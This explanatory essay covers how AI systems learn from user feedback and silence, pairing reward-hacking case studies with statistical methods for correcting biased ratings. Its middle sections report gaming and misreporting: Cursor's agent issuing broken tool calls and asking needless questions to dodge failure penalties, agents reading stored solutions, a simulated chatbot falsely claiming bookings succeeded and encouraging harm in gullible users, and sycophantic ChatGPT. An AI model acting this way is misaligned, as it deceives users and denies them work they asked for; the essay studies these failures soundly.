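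Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, make a similar distinction but keep some of what the other team discarded. They split each follow-up into parts and sort each part by its relation to the original request:

- A **fix** is something that any good answer needed, such as a correct fact. It changes the model's default behaviour. About 19% of the parts in real chats were fixes.
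- A **refinement** is an optional change, such as a kitchen analogy. A separate component learns when to add it. These made up about 43%.
- The other 38% gave **no reliable direction** for improving the answer. An unrelated request for a poem is one example.

On a test with simulated feedback, ordinary self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. Sorting the feedback before training raised the scores to 55.9 for Qwen and 53.2 for Ministral. When the researchers let refinements change Ministral's default behaviour along with the fixes, its score fell to 51.1. This supports the idea that training on one person's request can make a model worse for others, even when the request was sincere and the model understood it.

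Li and colleagues also found that simulated users gave fully usable feedback (relevant, specific and actionable) in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. The comparison covers only people who wrote back, so an assistant that learns well from simulated users has still had no practice with people who read the answer and leave.

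## How assistants exploited gaps in user feedback

Most of the experiments on follow-up messages trained a model once, on old conversations. Cursor, the code-editor company, trains on what customers do with the current version of a model, releases the new version to them and repeats the process. The model's behaviour therefore affects the evidence the company collects about it, and training can favour behaviour that leaves little evidence of failure, whether or not it helps users. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

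### When the best suggestion is none

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often the code isn't enough to predict what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting.

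Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain their solution with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

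When *p* is 0.4, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. When *p* is 0.1, it loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming they did the same amount of work, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and the number they didn't accept would fall from 70 to 49.

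GitHub reported a similar result in November 2025 for its Copilot assistant. A new model showed 24.5% fewer edit suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which works out to about 4% fewer accepted suggestions overall. GitHub had trained this model on scores from another language model, so a company can train a model to make fewer suggestions without treating a lack of user response as a reward. GitHub also found that some developers wanted fewer suggestions while others wanted more, so no single threshold will suit everyone.

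### What an ignored suggestion means

According to GitHub's documentation, a suggestion can be "accepted, dismissed, or ignored by continuing to type". Cursor's simplified reward has no separate value for ignored suggestions. Its stated aim is to discourage suggestions that programmers don't accept, which would include these. But a programmer who keeps typing may have disliked the suggestion, never looked at it, or agreed with it and typed the same thing by hand.

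Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, recorded all of these reactions among 55 students in a programming course. On average, a student accepted 17.1 suggestions with the Tab key and left them unchanged, typed out 1.3 others character by character, and ignored 36.3. In a log that recorded only the Tab key, about 3% of the suggestions that seemed ignored would have been used. This error is small, but the suggestions were one line long, and students may respond differently to longer ones.

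Timing can help to interpret rejections, but researchers use it in different ways. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind, because pilot studies suggested that people who reacted so fast hadn't considered the suggestion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) counts 30 seconds of inactivity as a "passive rejection", which would include pauses when a programmer had stopped to think. Even a suggestion that someone reads and rejects may have helped. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that has the wrong arguments but includes the function name the programmer had been trying to remember.

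*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) provides the best evidence that users who ignore a suggestion often mean "no". Copilot's developers stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, without changing the model, and explicit dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Many people had apparently ignored a suggestion the first time and dismissed it when it came back. They may have rejected it because of the timing rather than the code.

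Accepting a suggestion isn't a reliable judgement of its quality either. Hutchison and colleagues planted misleading suggestions, and students who pressed Tab more often also accepted far more of the planted ones. This is partly because someone who accepts everything will accept the mistakes too. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) found that choosing the suggestion with the highest predicted chance of acceptance can favour short ones, which aren't necessarily the most useful.

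Suppose 30% of programmers use a certain kind of suggestion, but a third of them type it out by hand instead of pressing Tab. Only 20% press Tab, so showing the suggestion earns an average reward of −0.05, and training makes the model stop showing it. After that, the log will contain few reactions that could correct the mistake. The harm is limited because programmers can still write the line themselves. Giving a model zero reward for doing nothing is riskier when somebody has asked it to do something.

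### Broken tool calls and unwritten code

Composer is Cursor's agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on training it in the five-hour cycle mentioned earlier. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Customers also waited 10.3% less time for a response, which could explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

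The team also described two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which are the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

Training can encourage an action that is missing from its data. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how, but a plausible mechanism is that the probabilities of a model's possible actions must add up to 1. Suppose that, on a hard task, a model makes a valid attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes further attempts less likely. The broken calls are left out of the data, so they aren't penalized, and their share grows as the share of valid attempts shrinks. Cursor fixed the problem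 by keeping the broken calls in the data and labelling them as negative examples.

A chat assistant could develop a similar habit if its developers repeatedly retrained it and discarded conversations in which the user didn't reply. Training would then penalise poor answers that provoked complaints but not equally poor ones that made users give up, so it could favour answers that discourage complaints. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided this because their models hadn't written the answers and so couldn't influence who replied.

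In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what the team calls a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

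To see why, suppose an edit the customer keeps earns 1, one the customer undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of surviving has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question is better. A question earns 0 even if the request was clear and the customer has to repeat it. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it, but they don't give the new formula. One possible remedy is to subtract 0.3 for an unnecessary question, which would make the risky edit the better choice.

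Both times, Composer gained because producing no result scored better than an attempt it could expect to fail. Tracking how many edits survived might not have exposed the second problem either, because a larger share of edits will survive if an agent makes only the safest ones, even though customers get less of the work they asked for.

### Simulated users whose ratings could be gamed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had earlier shown in simulation that training on ratings can go badly wrong. The researchers had language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. In each round, they trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

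In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. They rated the conversation before they could discover that the booking had failed.

In another experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful behaviour a good rating. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the other 98% seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to treat everyone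 else appropriately.

To see why such a small group was enough, suppose each user gives a score of 1 to the kind of answer they reward and −1 to the other kind.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 1.00 |

If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, giving everyone sound advice is clearly best. If it can, encouraging the 2% doesn't hurt its feedback from the others, so the incentive remains no matter how small the group is. The average barely changes, which makes the problem hard to notice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

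Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety training, but this helped little, even when it made up to 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking scenario it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. Users who decide not to travel have no failed booking to complain about, just as customers had no bad code to undo when Composer only asked questions.

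The researchers chose how their simulated users would react, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn it. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on real people's judgements taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study used paid evaluators, and a model usually knows nothing about them, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would single out vulnerable users.

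Later evidence from real products supports the general worry more than the specific one about targeting. Meta's experiment with heart reactions, described earlier, produced a milder form of reward hacking. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues found that the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the version that weighted hearts most heavily. That version sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

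Since a missing heart counted as 0, a user annoyed by an early goodbye produced the same label as one who read a good answer and didn't react. A goodbye raised the chance of a 1, and annoyance couldn't push the score below 0. The version with the most goodbyes also received the most hearts in the live test, so the researchers had to read its replies to find the problem. They addressed it by giving hearts less weight. A more moderate version still received 9.7% more hearts, and they saw no repeated goodbyes.

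Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Researchers are still working on how to detect such targeting, the subject of *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

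OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, finishing on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

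OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating records how someone felt about an answer when they rated it. A man who gets enthusiastic support for quitting his job may press thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later, but he is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

OpenAI doesn't discuss users who never rated a response, but they contributed nothing directly to the new reward. A user who found the flattery insincere and closed the window would have left no thumbs-down to offset another user's thumbs-up. OpenAI also looked at usage patterns in the trial before release, so that user's behaviour could have counted there. But if the user had used ChatGPT less for a few days, OpenAI would have had to guess why. If they had stopped asking personal questions but kept using it for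 work, total usage might hardly have changed.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a company trains a model on live customers, because the model can exploit any flaw in how their behaviour is collected and scored. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real customers have work to finish and are less forgiving. Each attempted hack therefore effectively serves as a bug report.

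The ChatGPT episode somewhat supports this argument. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, and two days of wide use helped to expose it. But the flattery was conspicuous, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Wide use might not expose an assistant that misled only a small group, especially if those people were pleased with its answers.

Cursor's examples give the argument less support. The team says that it caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and it doesn't say that customers' complaints revealed either hack. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) summarises a 2026 talk in which Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the company had found agents searching a project's stored history for solutions to their training tasks. His team now removes that history before a test begins.

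The larger problem is that dissatisfied customers may leave without giving any feedback, as chat logs have already shown. Suppose 200 customers are disappointed, and 100 of them complain while the other 100 quietly give up. If three of the complainers quietly gave up instead, complaints would fall by 3%, about as much as Cursor reported, although the agent would be no better. Surviving edits have a similar weakness, since code also stays unchanged when someone abandons the project. Neither possibility is a reason to think Composer got worse, but the two published figures don't rule them out.

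Jackson and colleagues say that if a reward truly captures what customers want, raising it will by definition produce a better model. That is correct, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what customers wanted. Customers who leave can't supply that missing information unless the company counts departures. Even then, the company may not know what to fix, because at one release every five hours, someone who quits after two frustrating weeks could have used as many as 67 versions.

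According to ZenML's summary of a team discussion at Cursor, the team considered whether customers switch to another model or stop using the product as possible training signals. But Cursor's report on Composer doesn't say how many customers left during the live comparison.

Cursor is also describing its own product, and it chose which results to publish. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the improvements of 2.28% and 3.13%, so readers can't tell how easily chance could have produced them. Copilot's developers have the same commercial interest, but they published margins of error and noted that one of their main results, a 10% fall in dismissed suggestions, wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. They also tracked how many people accepted suggestions on at least two different days, which could reveal some customers gradually leaving.

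Cursor's account of the two hacks is easier to believe than its figures for improvement, because the company had little to gain from inventing embarrassing failures. Robinson says that Cursor's engineers use its models all day and report what goes wrong, so they are unlikely to leave without complaining. They may notice a broken tool call sooner than most customers would, but they also know more about how the agent works and are less free to switch to a competitor.

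## Methods for telling the meanings of silence apart

Cursor's published complaint figures leave out customers who give up without complaining. To count them, a company has to learn what its silent users think, and it can't assume that they resemble the users who respond.

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 80% of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating, the company receives 160 thumbs-up (2% of 8,000) and 200 thumbs-down (10% of 2,000). Judging by the ratings alone, the company would estimate that 44% of users are satisfied.

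If the company knew the two response rates, it could divide each count by its rate. That gives 160/0.02 = 8,000 satisfied users and 200/0.10 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

But the log doesn't contain those rates. To learn that 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, the company would have to know how many satisfied users it has, which is what it was trying to find out. Like the unasked questions about miscarriage, these ratings are missing not at random, since dissatisfied users are more likely to leave one. Very different groups of users could produce the same log:

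| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 160 | 200 |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 160 | 200 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 160 | 200 |

A larger log wouldn't help. With ten times as many users, all three rows would produce 1,600 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down.

### Guessing the response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this as a problem with two equations and three unknowns. They tested several solutions on a public collection of chatbot answers, 62% of which were good according to GPT-4's scores. They then simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones.

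Judging by the simulated ratings alone, only 26% of the answers were good. Correcting for how often users rated each topic raised the estimate to 38%, which was still too low because dissatisfied users were also more likely to leave a rating within each topic. The best method gave an estimate of 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. It assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but allowed both figures to vary widely.

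The test conditions favored that assumption. The simulated users rated good answers between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic, with an average of 7%. With simulated users whose satisfaction did not affect whether they rated, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the raw ratings were off by only 2.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company adjust the assumption to its own product by supposing that about half its users are satisfied. In the example, 1.6% of users gave a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down, so the response rates would be 3.2% among satisfied users and 4% among dissatisfied ones. Dividing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts by these rates gives 5,000 satisfied and 5,000 dissatisfied users, the same 50% split the company assumed. They argue that the procedure isn't circular because the wide margins allow for a bad guess. The margins better reflect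 the uncertainty in the estimate, but they can't make it more precise. They also recommend checking the result against a small set of human-rated conversations, which requires evidence from outside the log.

### Surveying people at random

A company can get such evidence by choosing 1,000 conversations at random, whether or not the user rated anything, and asking those users if the answer solved their problem. If 240 of the 800 satisfied users and 100 of the 200 dissatisfied users reply, the survey will show 71% satisfaction. That is closer to the true 80% than 44% is, but still too low.

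The company can improve on this by picking 100 of the 660 people who didn't reply, again at random, and trying harder to reach them, perhaps with a payment. If all 100 reply, about 85 will say they were satisfied. Applying that share to all 660 gives an overall figure of 80%.

Some people will ignore the second request too. If only 60 of the 100 reply, and 51 of them are satisfied, the other 40 represent 264 of the original 1,000. Satisfaction would be 58% if all 264 were dissatisfied and 84% if all were satisfied. This range is wide, but apart from sampling error, it doesn't depend on any assumption about why people kept quiet. The same calculation for the original log gives a range from 1.6% to 98%.

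Surveys fail when people avoid them for the same reasons they avoid the assistant. Someone who doesn't want a company to know about a health question may also leave it out of the company's questionnaire, and someone who never opened the app won't be invited to take part. Frequent requests can also annoy people, though a company that surveys one conversation in a thousand will rarely ask the same person twice.

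In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, language models used as judges often overlooked corrections that users had asked for. Using such judges to guess silent users' missing answers would be cheaper, but they would overlook the same things in those users' conversations, and no complaint would reveal the mistake.

### Giving rare ratings more weight

Recommender researchers call the probability that a rating gets recorded its propensity. In propensity weighting, each recorded rating counts as 1/propensity ratings. If satisfied users rate 2% of the time, each thumbs-up stands for 50 people. To estimate the average of some quantity δ, such as the error of a prediction, over all *N* possible ratings, a developer calculates

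estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ (δ / propensity), summed over the recorded ratings.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, show that this is right on average if the propensities are correct and none of them is zero. They also explain how a small random sample can supply the propensities:

P(rates | opinion) = P(opinion | rates) × P(rates) / P(opinion)

In the example, 44.4% of ratings are positive, 3.6% of users leave one, and a random survey has found that 80% of users are satisfied. A satisfied user's propensity to leave a rating is therefore 0.444 × 0.036 / 0.80 = 2%, which the company couldn't have calculated from the log alone. The survey already provides an estimate of overall satisfaction, but the company still needs the weights to train a model on its ordinary ratings, which cover far more answers than the survey does.

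Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on Yahoo's music data, which contained over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves. Yahoo had also asked 5,400 of the users to rate ten songs picked at random. The researchers used 5% of these random ratings to estimate propensities and the rest to test predictions. Weighting cut the average error from 1.15 points to 0.81.

They also ran a simulated coat shop with 290 online workers, and estimated propensities from the characteristics of the shoppers and coats instead of using a random sample. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86 in this test. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the random sample may not explain the whole difference in results.

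The satisfaction estimate will be wrong if the propensities are wrong. If the company believes that 5% of dissatisfied users leave ratings when 10% do, it will count 4,000 of them and put satisfaction at 67%. That is still better than the uncorrected 44%, and in simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, even poor estimates of the propensities never did worse than ignoring the problem. But weighting cannot account for people who never rate. People who rate one answer in a thousand are also difficult, because each of their ratings counts a thousand times and a single odd one can distort the result.

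According to *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), weighting can remain biased even with accurate propensities if an unrecorded factor affects both what people think and whether they rate. Fear of being watched could be such a factor. The paper recommends training directly on both the random and the ordinary ratings, because using the random ones only to tune the weights leaves some of the bias.

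Weighting also treats every recorded reaction as sincere. If a user skips a cat video to keep her feed from filling with them, the method may change how much that skip counts, but the system will still treat it as a sign that she disliked the video.

### Changing what people believe about their data

To detect strategic avoidance, a company can show people the same content while telling them different things about what their behaviour will affect. A feed could do it this way:

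1. Choose a fixed set of videos and insert them at random into the feeds of everyone in the test.
2. Tell a random half of the users that what they do in this session will shape their later recommendations. Tell the other half, in a notice of the same length, that it won't. Both statements have to be true.
3. Decide in advance what to measure, such as the share of inserted videos that people skip within five seconds, counting only videos on subjects they have searched for before.
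4. Compare the two groups.

Suppose users skip 30% of these videos when they think their choices count and 22% when they think they don't. Both groups saw the same videos, so the content alone can't explain the eight-percentage-point difference. The exogeneity assumption has failed, and a developer who read every skip as dislike would underestimate how much people like these subjects.

Detecting a difference of this size would usually take about 500 people in each group, if each person saw one video. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 31,000.

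The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues had this structure, with random songs and different descriptions of the algorithm. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used an even simpler notice. They had 213 people play the responder in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session.

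Those 110 people rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other 103 did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. A second experiment found the same behaviour in people who knew that only others would face the AI. Rejecting $3 cost a player at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. People might be less willing to give up a video they wanted to watch.

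The second experiment complicates the test of the feed, because a user who behaves differently when her data counts may be protecting her own recommendations or trying to improve the system for others. A company can separate these motives by independently varying what it tells users about whether their data affects their own feed and whether it affects the shared model.

The study should also give the notices to different people instead of switching them for the same person. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour in a later session, even though the researchers had told them that their responses would no longer be used.

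If the two groups behave alike, people may be reacting only to the content, but there are other possibilities:

- They didn't notice the notice or didn't believe it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites research suggesting that most users neither understand chatbot companies' terms nor trust them to use data responsibly.
- They avoid things out of habit, whatever the notice says, as some of the music-player listeners may have done.
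- The notice had opposite effects that cancelled out. Some people may skip more to protect their feeds, while others watch longer to teach the algorithm.
- The test was too small.

A company can check whether participants believed the notice by asking some of them afterwards what they thought would happen to their data. It should also report the largest difference consistent with the results. A range of −1 to +1 percentage points among people who believed the notice is useful evidence that strategic skipping has little overall effect on those videos, and is much more informative than a report of "no significant difference".

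A positive result can also mislead, because a notice could create the caution it is supposed to measure. Most of the students who used the privacy panel built by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues said the study had made them more cautious. A third group that sees no notice would show whether the other two still behave like ordinary users.

The same design could reveal questions that people never send. If 5% of users ask about health under the ordinary terms, and 6% do when the company promises not to keep the conversation, then about one in six people who would ask under the promise don't ask without it. But to count those questions, the company has to record something about conversations it promised not to keep. The notice would need to say that the company counts broad subjects, which could deter some of the people it wants to hear from.

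### Asking one question

A notice can show that a group contains strategic users, but not whether a particular skip was strategic. To find that out, the system can ask the user. When someone skips a third furniture video, the feed could offer three replies: "not for me", "enough for now" and "ignore this".

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* distinguishes between uncertainty that more information from the user could resolve and uncertainty that it couldn't. A question helps with the first kind, but it's worth the interruption only if different answers would lead the system to do different things. If the feed would show fewer furniture videos whatever the user said, there is no reason to ask.

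Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask useful questions about people's taste in films. They started with complete descriptions of people's tastes, removed one detail at a time, and trained the model to ask the question that would recover it. The model learned to ask about broad subjects such as genre before particular directors. But the simulated users were language models that answered from the same descriptions. They replied "I don't know" when a description had no answer, and the simulation didn't include users who got bored, felt embarrassed or closed the app.

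The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle collecting points on a grid. They could judge the clips by the score or by the quality of the vehicle's decisions. Changing only the question moved choices towards the standard the researchers wanted, though the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

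A strategic user can give opposite answers to "Did you enjoy this?" and "Do you want more like this?" A company needs the second answer to choose what goes in her feed, and the first to model what people enjoy. If it asks one question and uses the reply for the other purpose, it will confuse enjoyment with wanting more, as it did when it interpreted the skip.

An assistant can't ask questions of a user who has already left, and Cursor's agent learned to ask too many, as the previous section described. Asking what someone is hiding may also be as intrusive as guessing.

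### A button for "do not learn from this"

Users can already avoid some consequences of their behaviour by browsing in private or keeping several accounts, as participants told Cen and colleagues. A button marked "do not learn from this" would let them do the same for a single video or question without skipping it.

Few companies have let users exclude individual conversations from training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of having their chats used for training, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had opted in. These choices cover training in general, so they don't help someone who is happy to share all but one of her conversations.

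Like the incognito mode that Haupt and colleagues proposed, such a button would make the remaining skips better evidence of dislike. But as with temporary chats, the company would learn little about what people prefer to watch or ask with learning turned off. Separate controls for personalization and for training a shared model could limit this loss. Someone who wants to keep cats out of her own feed may not mind helping to train the shared model, while someone with a medical question may want the opposite.

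There is little evidence on how often people would use such a button, though few of the people interviewed about reproductive health had used the privacy settings already available to them.

### False reports and missing ones

The methods described so far aim to recover opinions that people didn't give. Researchers have also designed methods to stop people from giving false ones. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting what they want.

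An example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how ordinary training fails this test. Two labellers, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about sources, help choose between two styles of answer. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while Style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources.

If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75 + 0 = 0.75, so the system picks A. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, A seems to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her. That lowers A's total to 0.5, so the system picks B. She gains 0.25, and the other labeller loses his entire 0.5. In the worst case mentioned earlier, one person does almost unlimited damage by exaggerating about a feature that nobody, including her, really cares about.

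The proposed remedy relies on medians. If five people want answers with a formality of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, the average is 5.4. The person who wants 9 can raise the average to 5.6 by claiming to want 10, but the median is 5 either way. The method estimates how much each labeller values each feature, then takes the median for each feature. To allow for error, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable estimates.

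Because the estimates contain errors, the protection is only approximate. The most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ × √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave more of the model's possible behaviour untested. Making four times as many comparisons halves the limit.

The paper proves that in the worst case, a perfectly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit for *k* labellers, or a tenth for ten people. The median method avoids this limit because it is only approximately strategyproof and assumes that a model can adjust each feature independently. If labellers are honest, its shortfall from the best model is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), with the second term also multiplied by a measure of how well the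 comparisons cover the best model. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If *k* doubles, *n*, the number of comparisons each labeller makes, has to quadruple to keep the second term constant.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives more influence to labellers whose past predictions were accurate. Each labeller estimates the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another, and loses influence in proportion to the squared error. A labeller who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. She therefore does best to report honestly, provided she wants lasting influence. The method works only if the company later finds out which answer customers preferred, and silent customers don't tell it. Hao and Duan tested the method on randomly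 generated preferences, not on real labellers.

Both methods limit the effect of false reports, but not of missing ones. In the strategyproof model, every labeller answers a fixed list of comparisons, and the guarantee compares honest answers with dishonest ones, not with silence. If the two people who want a formality of 3 and 4 don't answer, the median rises from 5 to 6, although nobody has lied. These methods suit a paid panel whose members have to answer. Ordinary users can leave, so a company that wants their views still needs a random sample.

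### Three ways to record a silence

In the example with 10,000 users, 9,640 left no rating. A developer could count each as dissatisfied, exclude them, or give each a probability of having been satisfied. Given the true response rates, 7,840 of the 9,640 were satisfied, so that probability is 81%.

| Treatment of the 9,640 silent users | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Count them as dissatisfied | 1.6% |
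| Discard them | 44% |
| Count each as 81% likely to be satisfied | 80% |

Counting silence as negative is defensible when mistakes do little harm and a random sample shows that most silent users were dissatisfied. Code suggestions come close to meeting both conditions, because programmers seldom type out a suggestion they have ignored, and they can still write the line themselves if the model stops offering it. A social chatbot might also qualify, but an assistant that answers questions about refunds would not.

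Discarding silence is defensible when its cause is unrelated to the quality of the answer, such as the user's bus arriving, or when any guess about the reason would be intrusive. The developer should still test the affected topics separately, since discarding the records doesn't improve the answers. Discarding silence is riskier when a company repeatedly trains a model on its own conversations, because the model may learn to fail in ways that leave no usable record.

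Keeping a probability is the best choice when the company has outside evidence for it. For a silent user in the example, training would minimise

−0.81 log *p* − 0.19 log(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the model's estimate that the user was satisfied. The penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.81, so the model learns neither that the answer failed nor that it certainly succeeded. But if the third row of the first table were true, the right probability would be 19%. A company that has only the log can't choose between 81% and 19%, and it would do better to collect a random sample than to train on a guess.

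A skip can have more than two explanations. Suppose a survey finds that when people skip furniture videos they have searched for before, 40% are tired of the subject for now, 30% are protecting their feeds, 20% have been interrupted and 10% have stopped liking the subject. The feed can show fewer such videos for a week, which suits everyone except the people who were interrupted, without recording that any of them dislikes furniture. After that, it can show another one. If the woman from the first example watches it, she hasn't stopped liking the subject, but if she skips it, she may still be protecting her feed.
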